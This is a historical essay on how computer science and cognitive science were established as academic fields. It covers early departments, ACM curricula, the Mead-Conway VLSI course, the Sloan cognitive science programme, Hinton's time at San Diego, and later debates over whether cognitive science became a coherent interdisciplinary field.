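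At Stanford, George Forsythe had to move computer science out of the mathematics department to hire professors of artificial intelligence and programming languages. He had come in the 1950s as a specialist in numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate accurately with approximate numbers, and in 1961 he helped to found a computer science division inside the mathematics department. A mathematics department would have had little reason to appoint the professors he and his colleagues wanted, because their subjects "certainly were not research mathematics", as MathWorks, a software company, writes in a history of the department.

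Stanford made the division a separate department in January 1965, with permission to grant master's degrees and doctorates. In 1964, according to a timeline from the Jio Institute, Forsythe had only two other professors, two visitors he was trying to keep and one instructor. Yet he went on to train students who had a "remarkable" influence on numerical analysis and computer science, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *George Elmer Forsythe*. That is a tribute and probably generous, but it also mentions that he chose problems wisely and was never too busy to see a student.

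Many people still doubted that there was a subject to teach. Donald Knuth, whom Forsythe later recruited, told Web of Stories that in the early 1960s he would never have believed computing could become an academic discipline. The doubts also affected funding. Officials in Washington tended to regard computing as applied mathematics, so they asked mathematicians which projects to fund.

Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon, who all worked at Carnegie, answered the doubters in *Computer Science* (1967), a letter published in *Science* that September. They began by arguing that wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science to study them. Computers exist, and the phenomena around them are varied and complex, so computer science is the study of computers.

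Newell and colleagues then responded to six objections. One was that computers are artificial and so obey no fixed laws. They replied that chemists study silicones and zoologists study hybrid corn. Another was that the meaning of "computer" would keep changing, and they pointed out that physics had not always included radioactivity. They also rejected the idea that computer science was the study of algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs carry out, because they used "computers" to mean machines together with their programs.

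Two further objections mattered more for whether universities needed new departments. Critics compared the computer to a thermometer, an instrument that scientists use but that has no science of its own. Newell and colleagues answered that no existing science covered the computer's behaviour, and that studying it led to more questions about computers. Critics also called the subject a branch of electronics, mathematics or psychology. Newell and colleagues replied that sciences can overlap, as biology and chemistry do in biochemistry. The last objection was that computers belong to engineering, and they answered that computers belong to science as well.

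The letter makes a good case for letting people study computers, but a weaker one for giving the subject its own department, since many phenomena don't have one. It also gives a teacher little help, because a student who accepted every word would still not know how to tell good computer science from bad. Forsythe admitted in *What to Do Till the Computer Scientist Comes* (1967), dated the same day as the letter, that there was "less than total agreement" about what computer science was.

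Newell and Simon came closer to describing a method in a 1975 prize lecture, which is among the University at Buffalo's *Required Readings for CSE/PHI 4/584* (2007). They called each new machine or program an experiment. A researcher who builds a program to prove theorems can run it a few times and see that it has too many possibilities to search. The researcher doesn't need to build a hundred copies and do statistics on them, because anyone can inspect the program to find out why it failed. A supervisor could teach a student to work this way, however either of them defined computer science.

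### How a committee fixed a syllabus

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for the field, started working on a curriculum before there was agreement on a definition of computer science. Its committee on computer science courses began informally in 1962 by organising panel discussions at conferences. In 1965 it published a preliminary list of 16 courses and invited comments. In 1968 it published *Curriculum 68*, which had 22 courses with detailed outlines and reading lists (reprinted with the ACM's later recommendations in ACM, 1983).

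| Level | Courses |
|---|---|
| Basic | Introduction to Computing; Computers and Programming; Introduction to Discrete Structures; Numerical Calculus |
| Intermediate | Data Structures; Programming Languages; Computer Organization; Systems Programming; Compiler Construction; Switching Theory; Sequential Machines; Numerical Analysis I and II |
| Advanced | Formal Languages and Syntactic Analysis; Advanced Computer Organization; Analog and Hybrid Computing; System Simulation; Information Organization and Retrieval; Computer Graphics; Theory of Computability; Large-scale Information Processing Systems; Artificial Intelligence and Heuristic Programming |

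The four basic courses and the first four intermediate ones made up the undergraduate core. The committee was especially pleased with the discrete structures course, which taught the logic, sets and networks of points and lines that computer scientists use more often than most engineers do.

The committee's members reached agreement partly by not trying to settle the hardest questions. They noted the dispute over what to call the subject and chose "computer science". They sorted topics under three broad headings, covering how to represent information, the systems that process it and common kinds of application, and conceded that any such scheme was somewhat arbitrary. Then they turned the topics into courses and decided which had to come first, though they expected this order to change. Students had to pass six other courses before taking Systems Programming, for example, which would take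 at least three terms.

The committee revised the first draft in response to comments. It kept 11 of the 16 courses in some form, split two others into two courses each, dropped three, which it considered part of other disciplines, and added seven new ones.

The committee could also copy working departments. Conte was a member, and Purdue, whose degree closely resembled the final recommendations, was one of the places where the committee tried them out. *Curriculum 68* therefore described what some departments already did as much as it introduced anything new, which probably made it easier for others to follow.

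It was much less useful for training researchers. The committee discussed how to develop guidelines for doctorates but found it too difficult to make specific recommendations. It also warned universities not to start undergraduate degrees too soon, because large numbers of students could lower standards. The warning had little effect. About a third of the American universities that awarded doctorates already had such a degree or expected to have one by 1970.

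Universities seem to have taken up the core quickly. Hemmendinger's *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines for Undergraduate CS Education* describes a 1971 survey of 26 institutions that offered doctorates in the field. Each of the eight core courses, or something similar, was taught at 22 to 25 of them. Only 14 had undergraduate programmes, and seven to nine of these offered most of the intermediate core courses to undergraduates. The survey cannot show how many departments would have taught the same things anyway, but it suggests that a student moving between large departments by then would have found much that was familiar.

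### Hamming's call for a laboratory course

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, thought the committee's report was excellent but included too little practical work. In *One Man's View of Computer Science*, Hamming (1969) proposed that every student, undergraduate or graduate, should have to design, build, debug and document a program of reasonable size, such as a simplified compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions a machine can carry out. Teachers would judge the program's style, efficiency, reliability and documentation, and a student who did badly on any one would fail.

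The course descriptions support his complaint. Most of the core's laboratory hours were in the basic courses. Systems Programming and Compiler Construction each had three hours of lectures a week and no laboratory. The committee wanted students to have realistic programming experience, but suggested that they might get it from summer jobs or part-time work in a computer centre. Hamming thought this would rarely work and that departments should teach realistic programming themselves.

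Hamming's evidence came from several capable friends who wanted to hire programmers. They had told him that graduates could not finish anything on time and wrote clever programs that did not really work. He blamed the teachers, too many of whom had "the instincts of a pure mathematician". He argued that a pure mathematician solves the problem as given, while an applied one also has to ask whether it was the right problem and whether anyone should spend money on the answer. Asking those questions is a large part of research taste, and students can't get much practice at it from exercises that somebody else has set up.

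Hamming had once opposed heavy mathematics requirements because they would have kept out many of the best programmers, but he unhappily changed his mind when he saw how much mathematics future systems would need. He also noticed that "the teacher tries to make the student into a copy of himself". His own remedy may have done this to some extent, since it would have made students more like engineers at Bell Laboratories, where he worked.

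The ACM's next curriculum, in 1978, shifted towards programming but did not really do what Hamming had asked. It moved discrete structures from the computing core to a more advanced mathematics course, and none of the core courses required any university mathematics. In 1986 a group of teachers from liberal arts colleges called the 1978 curriculum obsolete because it failed to explain the principles of the subject. The ACM returned discrete structures to the core in 2001. Hemmendinger reports that by then a survey of about 150 departments had found that many still used the 1978 courses. A published syllabus can save a new department years of work, but teachers may keep using it for twenty years.

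### Revising a textbook while teaching from it

In the late 1970s, most people who could design a complicated chip worked for semiconductor companies and had to know a great deal about how their own factory made chips. Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, and Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, created a curriculum to teach chip design to computer science students who knew almost nothing about manufacturing.

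Mead and Conway simplified the rules for designing chips. A designer has to know how thin a wire can be and how close it can be to the next one, and these limits differ between factories. Mead and Conway expressed them as multiples of one length, called lambda. If a wire must be two lambda wide, a factory with a lambda of three micrometres will make it six micrometres wide. When a better factory reduces lambda to two micrometres, the same drawing gives a wire four micrometres wide. Some professional designers disliked the rules because they wasted space on the chip, but a student could learn them in weeks.

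Mead and Conway began circulating draft chapters of their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, in 1977. Teachers at a few universities used the chapters in class while Mead and Conway were still writing the rest, so they could correct whatever confused people. The book came out in 1980, after several rounds of classroom use and correction.

Conway taught the course at MIT in the autumn of 1978. Her students learned the method in the first part of the term and then designed their own chips. She sent the designs over the ARPANET to colleagues in Palo Alto, who combined them into one production run. Early the next year, the students had finished chips to test. In 1979 her group did the same for about a dozen universities and more than 80 designs. ARPA then paid for a chip service, MOSIS, that adopted the same process.

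This was close to the laboratory course Hamming had wanted, but with a stricter test of students' work. Even a teacher who had never designed a commercial chip could see whether a student's chip did what the student had intended. The course also tested the draft textbook, since a bad explanation would show up in that term's designs. The ACM's committee had also tried out its recommendations, at Purdue and elsewhere, but ten years passed between its 1968 curriculum and the next.

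The committee, however, had the much bigger job of describing a whole degree that an ordinary university could teach with a few lecturers and some time on a computer. Mead and Conway had only one course to fill, and they had help from Xerox's staff, the ARPANET and a willing factory. Their method also suited chip design unusually well because a few months were enough to make and test a chip. Teaching from drafts at several universities would have been a poor way to decide whether computer science students should learn logic, but it looks like the better way to find out what students need in a new subject that has a test like that.

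### The staff shortage around 1980

By the time the textbook appeared, many universities could not find enough people to teach their existing courses. Rice and Rosen recall that almost every computer science department had unfilled posts throughout the 1970s. Many large companies were trying to hire the same people, much as AI companies recruit from universities today.

The number of students rose much faster than the number of potential teachers. American universities awarded 89 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1966 and 42,000 in 1986, according to the National Academies. The number of new doctorates levelled off between 1976 and 1982, while undergraduate numbers climbed steeply, and a growing share of new PhDs took their first job in industry.

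Between 80 and 100 first-year students a year chose computer science at Purdue in the early 1970s, and more than 500 did in 1981. The university offered the department more posts, but the department could not fill the ones it had, so classes grew. One graduate course on compilers had more than 80 students and nobody to help with the marking, so the teacher could hardly have examined each student's program as Hamming had proposed. The ACM's committee had feared this in 1968.

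Research suffered too, because the subject was becoming more experimental and departments lacked the machines and space. In 1979 a group led by Jerome Feldman of the University of Rochester urged the government to pay for better equipment, so that people who wanted to build large systems would have a reason to stay at a university. The next year department heads met at Snowbird, Utah, and warned in a report, *A Discipline in Crisis*, that industry was hiring away the people who should have been training the next generation.

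The National Science Foundation responded with its programme to equip departments for experimental work. It was still funding this kind of support in 1992, when it planned to spend $19 million, a little under a tenth of its computing budget, according to the National Academies. At Purdue, research funding rose from $447,000 in 1980 to $3.6 million in 1989. The department moved into a renovated building with room for teaching laboratories in 1985, but was short of space again in 1989.

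The pressure also eased for reasons that had little to do with these remedies. In 1985, only a little over 300 of Purdue's new students chose computer science. Nationally, the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science fell to 25,000 by 1995, partly because students' interests and the job market had changed, and partly because some universities steered students into other departments.

The number of computer science doctorates began to grow again after 1982. Foreign nationals without permanent residence earned about 20 per cent of them in the early 1970s and 40 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s. The share of new PhDs going straight into industry was still rising in 1995, so universities had eased the shortage by training more people, not by keeping a larger share of them.

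## Cognitive science research centres and the Sloan programme

Cognitive science is the study of how people, and machines that do similar work, perceive, remember, reason and use language. Its founders wanted to combine parts of psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. The first computer scientists had struggled to define their subject, whereas cognitive scientists had to connect six subjects, most of which already had their own degrees, methods and standards of evidence. A student could be thoroughly trained in one and learn almost nothing about the others.

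All six disciplines can help explain how a person understands a sentence. A linguist can describe the rules that make it grammatical, a psychologist can time people as they read it, and a computer scientist can write a program that answers questions about it. Neuroscientists study what happens in the brain, anthropologists compare cultures, and philosophers ask what it is for words to have meaning.

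It was easy to make mistakes when combining two of these subjects. The linguist Noam Chomsky had described how transformations could turn one sentence structure into another. In 1962 the psychologist George Miller found that sentences with more transformations were harder to process and remember, and inferred that the mind works much as the grammar does. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report in *History and core themes* that later experiments gave mixed results. Chomsky was describing what speakers know about their language, not the steps they take when using it, and a psychologist who had never worked with linguists could easily miss the difference.

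### The Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies

When Miller was a graduate student at Harvard in the early 1940s, most American experimental psychologists were behaviourists, who thought that a science should deal only with behaviour that other people can observe. Miller (2003) recalled in *The cognitive revolution* that he learned to translate his ideas into their vocabulary, calling memory "learning" and language "verbal behavior". A scientist's reputation could depend on doing this well. Learning to do it was the kind of training in commitment that Kuhn described, and in 1951 Miller still declared a behaviourist bias in the preface to a book on language.

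Miller dates the beginning of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, Chomsky presented his theory of grammar, and Miller talked about the limits of short-term memory. He left convinced that all three were working on parts of the same problem, though he admitted that this was more intuition than reasoning.

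Four years later Miller and Jerome Bruner, a social psychologist, opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. At the time, the university divided psychology between two departments, and Miller was in Psychology while Bruner was in the other. In a recollection published by the Association for Psychological Science, Bruner said they also taught a course on cognition together, which Miller suggested listing under Psychology because that department needed "a nudge" more than Bruner's did. Miller told the historian Jamie Cohen-Cole that both men had worked across disciplines during the war and wanted to do so again.

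The Harvard Crimson's *Psychological Center Seeks Financial Aid* (1960) reported $125,000 for the centre from the Carnegie Foundation and $20,000 from the Ford Foundation. Harvard was to provide most of the support, including professors' salaries and a building. The centre was a place to work rather than a department. Its directors kept their professorships elsewhere in the university, and its graduate students earned ordinary Harvard doctorates.

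*Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007) lists people who passed through the centre, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Susan Carey and Donald Norman, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Roman Jakobson, the mathematicians Benoit Mandelbrot and Seymour Papert, a paediatrician and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Another frequent visitor, Ulric Neisser, wrote the 1967 textbook that named cognitive psychology and introduced many students to it.

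The centre gave graduate students more teachers than a single department could. Dan Slobin, whose adviser was Bruner, told the Association for Psychological Science that Bruner involved him in the centre immediately and that a whole group of thinkers there became his guides. Bruner also got him his job at Berkeley. Students who crossed disciplines still needed a department to hire them, and a well-known adviser could help.

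Cohen-Cole finds that collaboration between disciplines at the centre declined over time. At first its members traded ideas and methods, and Chomsky and Miller wrote long technical chapters together on the mathematics of language. Several years later, once the research was well under way, people from different disciplines mostly worked in parallel. This may have been a result of success, since researchers who have found a productive method have less reason to learn another. But a student who arrived late probably experienced less exchange between disciplines than one who arrived in 1960, even if their colleagues' fields were equally varied.

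The centre closed in 1972, and Harvard University's *Jerome Bruner* records that Bruner left for Oxford the same year. The dates don't prove that his departure caused the closure, but the centre was easy to close when a founder left because its professors all belonged to other departments and nobody's degree or permanent post depended on it.

Miller considered the centre a success because its "bright young graduates" became important psychologists. Harvard University's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (2007), written for an exhibition, credits the centre's alumni with founding cognitive science programmes worldwide. Neither source is impartial, and Harvard could attract very able people without a new centre. Even so, the centre was much better at producing independent researchers than at outlasting its founders. One of those researchers, Donald Norman, later ran a similar experiment in California.

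### Sloan and the six disciplines

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, became interested in the field in 1976. It had just finished a neuroscience programme, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. Researchers at Harvard called such work cognitive studies, and those at Carnegie Mellon called it information-processing psychology. The vice-presidents chose "cognitive science", the name used at San Diego.

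The programme might have been much narrower. Kenneth Klivington, a member of the foundation's staff, had talked to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was considering recommending that the foundation invest in artificial intelligence. Miller learned of this in 1977 and argued, "shamelessly" he said, that the money would be spent on computers. He said that artificial intelligence was only part of a larger movement involving at least six disciplines. The foundation welcomed his argument because it was already sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment.

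Sloan then assembled a committee from the different fields to describe the state of cognitive science in 1978 and recommend what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Its members knew their own subjects and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours of discussion they became unwilling to judge one another's fields, so each summarized his or her own, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" a report.

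The report's only figure, which became famous, showed the six disciplines as the corners of a hexagon, with a line between two of them wherever researchers were already using the tools of both. Psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, for instance, and studies of the brain's evolution joined anthropology to neuroscience. The committee drew lines for 11 of the 15 possible pairs. By 2003 Miller thought that respectable research existed for all 15.

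The textbook *Cognitive Science*, in its third edition, calls the hexagon a poor model of the field. Psychologists disagree about a great deal but share experimental techniques, and philosophers share a set of problems and a commitment to rigorous argument. The hexagon draws lines between existing disciplines but does not show what cognitive scientists share. The textbook also criticises the committee for treating neuroscience as one subject, when its branches study everything from single molecules to the whole brain. It instead proposes a three-dimensional diagram that sorts research by the ability studied, the tools used and the level at which researchers examine the brain or mind.

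*Stabilizing cognition*, a more sympathetic reading in *Theory & Psychology*, argues that cognitive science could become an institution only by alternating between agreement and variety. It also argues that a single approach to cognition may be neither possible nor desirable.

The textbook is right that a student could not use the hexagon to decide what to learn, but a funder did not need a unified theory to decide which groups should talk to one another. The ACM's curriculum committee had likewise not needed a settled definition of computer science. The hexagon was more misleading about how equally the six disciplines had taken part. Miller himself thought that psychology, linguistics and computer science were central and the other three peripheral. Abrahamsen and Bechtel found that the first volume of the journal *Cognitive Science*, from 1977, had eight articles by computer scientists,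 six by psychologists and one by authors from both fields.

After a second committee reviewed the report, the foundation gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Miller does not give the total or break it down into research, fellowships and meetings, so readers cannot estimate the cost per person trained from his account. He describes one of the smaller grants, which went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School. A grant to the University of California, San Diego, helped pay for a 1979 conference at La Jolla that became the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society.

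### How Geoffrey Hinton came to San Diego

San Diego also used Sloan's money to bring in junior researchers. Norman had joined its new psychology department in the 1960s, along with David Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist. In the mid-1970s Rumelhart became dissatisfied with the usual practice of modelling thought as a program that applies rules to symbols one step at a time. James McClelland, an experimental psychologist who arrived in 1974, had similar doubts. According to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research, the two found over coffee that both were trying to model how a word affects the way people see its letters, and decided to work together.

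Their model was an early neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Such networks had gone out of fashion after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 on what the simplest ones could not do.

Geoffrey Hinton had been working on neural networks in Britain, with little encouragement. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that most meetings with his doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, were shouting matches. He kept promising to switch to symbolic methods if his networks did not work within six months, and then asking for another six. When he was writing his thesis, Britain had almost no university jobs in artificial intelligence, because an official report by the mathematician James Lighthill had strongly criticised the field.

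In DeepLearning.AI's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton recalled seeing an advertisement for Sloan fellowships in California. San Diego turned him down at first, so he accepted another postdoctoral post. Within two hours, San Diego telephoned to offer him a place, and he took it. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists him as a visiting scholar in the university's cognitive science programme from October 1978 to September 1980.

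Hinton said it was the first place he had been where people welcomed attempts to relate the brain to psychology. He also got responsibility quickly. In June 1979, eight months after he arrived, he and another visiting scholar, the psychologist James Anderson, organised a small conference at the university. The neuroscientists, psychologists, mathematicians, electrical engineers and artificial intelligence researchers at the conference discovered that their projects had a lot in common. Hinton and Anderson then edited the papers into a book, published in 1981.

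Working with people from other fields also suited the way Hinton had learned to do research. Longuet-Higgins had taught him to work out his own solution to a problem before looking up anyone else's. Alexey Guzey later gave similar advice to newcomers to alignment. Hinton thinks this works for someone with "good friends who do read the literature". For neuroscience he relied on Terrence Sejnowski, who also joined the San Diego group. A trainee alone in a department of one discipline would have more trouble finding such friends.

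### What the group produced

Hinton returned to Britain in 1980, then spent the first half of 1982 at San Diego as a visiting assistant professor. That January, Rumelhart and McClelland reorganised their laboratory as the parallel distributed processing group. Several members had recently finished their doctorates. Francis Crick, by then interested in vision, came to some of the meetings.

In early 1982 Rumelhart, Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams developed a version of backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers of connections. Older methods could train only one layer because they had no way to calculate how much to change a connection deep inside the network when the final answer was wrong.

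Suppose a chain has two connections, with strengths 0.5 and 2. An input of 1 gives an output of 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the right answer is 2. Strengthening the first connection by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.02, while strengthening the second by 0.01 would raise it by only 0.005. The first has four times the effect, so backpropagation changes it four times as much. If it adds 0.2 to the first and 0.05 to the second, the output becomes 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, which is closer to 2. Backpropagation calculates these effects for every connection, working backwards from the output, and repeats the process many times.

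The group's demonstration drew on psychology and computer science. They trained a network on family relationships such as "Mary has mother Victoria", giving it the first two terms and asking for the third. The trained network represented each person by features such as nationality and generation, which nobody had programmed in. Many psychologists saw a concept as a bundle of features, while artificial intelligence researchers tended to define it by its relations to other concepts. The network could convert one kind of description into the other. *Nature* published the paper in 1986. Hinton had guessed that the psychologist Stuart Sutherland would be a referee and had spent a long time explaining the result to him. Hinton thinks the journal accepted the paper because Sutherland was impressed that the network had learned features that people could interpret.

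Rumelhart and McClelland published the group's two volumes, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the same year. Hinton had helped plan them but withdrew as an editor in 1985 because he thought a different kind of network had a better future. He later called this "a big mistake". Researchers have cited the volumes more than 30,000 times, and developers still use backpropagation to train AI systems.

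### Whether Sloan caused the meeting

Sloan did not create the group that Hinton joined. Rumelhart and McClelland were already at San Diego, already interested in neural networks and already funded by the National Science Foundation. According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), the Office of Naval Research also funded the work. The two psychologists would probably have kept building networks even if Sloan had spent all its money at MIT.

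Hinton's arrival is a different matter. He had few prospects in Britain, he answered an advertisement for Sloan's fellowships, and he was about to go somewhere else. The Golden Goose Award's account credits Sloan's money with bringing him and other junior scientists together, even though the award's organisers have good reason to stress federal grants. Two years in the same department also gave Hinton and Rumelhart much more time to learn from each other than they would have had if they had met later at a conference.

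It is harder to credit Sloan with backpropagation itself. Hinton says the algorithm was mainly Rumelhart's idea and that others invented it independently, one of them several years earlier. Few researchers had noticed the earlier version. Sloan probably contributed most by helping to bring together people who could show psychologists and computer scientists why the method mattered.

The foundation deserves little credit for foresight in choosing Hinton, since San Diego rejected him first. A reviewer in 1980 would have seen a successful conference and a book on the way, but no new learning method. The San Diego fellowship is famous because of what happened afterwards, so it is an example of selection on success. To judge such fellowships, one would need to know what became of Sloan's other visitors, including any who learned a second discipline and then could not find a job in either.

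Hinton came close to that. After the fellowship he went back to Britain, to a psychology unit in Cambridge that he called the kind of place one had to go to do artificial intelligence. He later got a post at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell thought neural networks were nonsense but wanted one person in the department working on them in case he was wrong. A visiting post can give someone time to learn from another field, but to make a career of it they also need a department that will tolerate the work.

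### After Sloan's money

Miller regretted that Sloan did not follow up the programme. Seminars and symposia across the disciplines flourished for several years, and many scholars became familiar with work outside their own fields. He thought these exchanges had a lasting effect, though some veterans doubted that the programme had worked or that cognitive science was really a single subject. Miller came to prefer the plural, "the cognitive sciences". *McClelland VITA*, McClelland's CV, lists a Sloan-supported research group on memory from 1985 to 1987, so the foundation did not drop the area at once.

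Neuroscience, which Miller had considered peripheral, became much more important. He credits Gazzaniga's small grant with starting what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces mental abilities. The James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts later put $12 million into that field. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported that they planned to give $1.2 million to each of six institutions over three years. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* said that a primary goal was to support exceptional postdoctoral work that was underfunded or unlikely to be funded. So some of Sloan's work found new funders, though they paid for a neighbouring field and not for all the disciplines in the hexagon.

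The San Diego group had scattered by the late 1980s. Rumelhart went to Stanford, McClelland to Carnegie Mellon and Hinton to the University of Toronto, and all three trained students of their own. Two of Hinton's Toronto students worked with him on the image-recognition network that led many computer scientists to take up neural networks in 2012. According to UC San Diego, its department of cognitive science was the world's first, and its founders came from the wider circle of psychologists and linguists Hinton had worked with there.

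## Cognitive science departments and degrees

Cognitive scientists had their own journal and society for several years before any university gave them a full department. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, names four founders of the journal *Cognitive Science*, which began in 1977. Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak worked in artificial intelligence, while Allan Collins and Donald Norman were psychologists who thought psychology had a lot to learn from artificial intelligence. In 1979 Collins, Schank and Norman set up the Cognitive Science Society, which took over the journal and started an annual conference. Linguists and programmers at different universities could now read each other's work and meet to argue about it, but most of their students still took degrees in linguistics or computer science.

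In 1986, the University of California, San Diego, decided to create a cognitive science department. By then, according to UC San Diego's *Department History*, researchers across campus had been sharing classes, seminars and projects for years, and had started an interdisciplinary PhD. UC San Diego credits Norman, the language researcher Jeff Elman and Jean Mandler with founding the department. The department could appoint its own professors and design its own courses, which few groups of cognitive scientists could do at the time.

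### A department and a shared programme

In May 1993 the National Science Foundation held a workshop on how colleges were teaching cognitive science. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) reports the discussion among its 18 academic participants and the results of a survey of 15 programmes. More than 40 American institutions had an undergraduate programme by then, but only a few, including San Diego, Brown and MIT, had a department. The rest mostly borrowed their teachers, and many of their courses, from existing departments. Vassar, a liberal arts college, had one of the better-supported shared programmes.

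| | San Diego (own department) | Vassar (shared programme) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced courses for everyone | Ten one-quarter courses on cognitive phenomena, neuroscience and modelling | Courses on perception and action, knowledge and cognition, and methods, and a seminar |
| Other required courses | Calculus, logic and statistics, programming, neurobiology | An introduction to the field; statistics and experimental design, taught by psychologists |
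| Student's choice | Three electives, or six for a science degree | One of four tracks, each with seven courses from other departments |
| Thesis | Honours students only | Everyone |

Every San Diego graduate had programmed both rule-based models and neural networks. Vassar had tracks in formal models, cross-species studies, language, and learning and development, so two students with the same degree could have quite different technical skills. But every Vassar student had to carry out a research project. This is easier to arrange at a small college than at a large university, and Stillings considered mentored research a highly effective way to give students depth.

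When programs borrowed courses from other departments, students had to do much of the work of combining the disciplines. A student interested in language might take syntax from a linguist, the psychology of language from a psychologist and language processing from a computer scientist, then have to work out alone how the subjects fitted together. George Miller had got this wrong in 1962, when he took Chomsky's grammar for a description of mental steps. Stillings thought that a course of one or two terms could connect most of the material, but admitted that such courses were hard to design and sometimes failed.

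Students also had too much to learn. Statistics, experimental design, programming, logic, calculus and laboratory neuroscience could fill seven or eight courses, well over half of a major. Most programmes let students choose among these or count one course towards two requirements. Professors who taught graduate students sometimes complained that students with cognitive science degrees knew a little about everything and lacked depth. They found that students from traditional departments knew one discipline well but didn't know many of the things a cognitive scientist needs.

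Few students chose cognitive science. A typical programme attracted 1 or 2 per cent of each year's students, though Stillings hoped for 2 to 4 per cent. Small colleges averaged about four or five majors a year, and years with three or fewer were fairly common. These figures came from teachers at the workshop and in the survey, because national surveys had no separate category for cognitive science. Britain had only nine undergraduate courses, at five institutions, in 2007–08, according to *Supporting academics teaching on Cognitive Science courses*.

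### Supervisors and jobs

Doctoral students at UC San Diego can choose between the two arrangements. For those in the department, *Requirements for the PhD in Cognitive Science* lists three foundation courses, one each on the brain, behaviour and computation. Students must also complete laboratory rotations and a second-year project, so they can see how several researchers work before they commit to a dissertation.

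The university's catalogue entry, *Cognitive Science*, describes the alternative, a joint PhD with one of eight other departments, from anthropology to sociology. Applicants enter through this home department and must meet both its requirements and those of the interdisciplinary programme. The home department therefore has a large say in who gets in and probably in who supervises them. A linguistics student who wants to build neural networks may need a second mentor elsewhere. One American doctoral programme requires every student to have two co-advisers from different disciplines.

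A joint degree helps a student find a job, because a linguistics department, for example, knows what a doctorate in linguistics means. Someone with a doctorate in cognitive science alone has few cognitive science departments to apply to and may have to persuade another department that they can teach its courses. In *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) defend the usual compromise of training students to a world-class standard in at least one discipline's methods and giving them a working knowledge of others. They call trying to make every student an expert in all of them "a fool's errand", because a PhD isn't long enough.

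Stillings thought that cognitive science gave undergraduates a fairly narrow reach into the job market and that many students saw it as hopelessly abstract. By contrast, UConn's *Cognitive Science Undergraduate Program* lists medicine, law, business and information science, as well as doctorates, among the paths its graduates take, but the page is meant to attract students and gives no numbers.

### What happened to cognitive science?

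Rafael Núñez and five colleagues asked this question in the title of a 2019 article. They distinguished a multidisciplinary field, to which several disciplines contribute separately, from an interdisciplinary one, in which the disciplines have combined into a coherent whole. They believed that cognitive science was meant to develop from the first into the second, and looked for evidence that it had. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) summarises their four kinds of data.

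- **Authors.** They recorded the affiliations of the authors of 1,020 articles published in *Cognitive Science* since 2000. Psychology was heavily overrepresented and anthropology almost absent. Fewer than 10 per cent of affiliations were with departments or programmes in cognitive science.
- **Citations.** They examined which journals *Cognitive Science* cited and which cited it in 2000, 2007 and 2014. Psychology dominated here too.
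- **Professors.** They looked at the subjects in which professors of cognitive science had taken their own doctorates. Psychology was again prominent, and nobody had trained in anthropology. The mixture also varied greatly from one department to another.
- **Degree programmes.** They compared what programmes required students to study and found no consistent curriculum. Not one required a course in anthropology.

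Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". They also judged it by the standard of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought a successful research programme has a "hard core" of shared assumptions and keeps leading to new discoveries. In their view, cognitive scientists had never agreed on such a core.

Later data support the finding about psychology. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, analysed articles from 2012 to 2022. Psychology departments supplied 57 per cent of first authors in the leading journals *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, and 50 per cent in the society's conference proceedings. The figure for *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, was 59 per cent. Eight of the ten most common keywords were the same in both fields. "Computational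 modelling" and "language acquisition" were in the top ten only in cognitive science.

Psychology's share of the journal may have stopped growing. Gentner found that psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in a small sample from 1978 and more than half in 2008, and gloomily predicted a complete takeover by 2038. But the share of submitted papers labelled as psychology fell from 78 per cent in the early 2000s to 71 per cent in 2015–2019, according to figures from Richard Cooper that Gentner reports. Authors could choose more than one label. The share labelled as artificial intelligence or computer science fell further, from 25 to 12 per cent, even though two of the journal's four founders came from that field.

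These figures suggest where students will find jobs. A new PhD who wants to publish in the field's main journal will probably work in a psychology department. Gentner also complained that reviewers tended to insist on experiments with human subjects, and wanted them to accept a good simulation or a study of existing texts without such an experiment. That habit would quickly affect a student trained mainly in programming.

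### Objections to the measures

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published 11 commentaries on the article. One of them, *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (Schunn, 2019), criticised Núñez and colleagues' citation analysis. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar journals or groups of journals until all of them form a single tree. A journal with equally close ties to psychology and linguistics has to go on one branch, so its ties to the other field are hard to see. A map with links in several directions would suit an interdisciplinary field better.

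Schunn also noticed that between 2000 and 2014 the main cognitive science journals had formed a tighter group and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. This would be odd if psychology were absorbing cognitive science.

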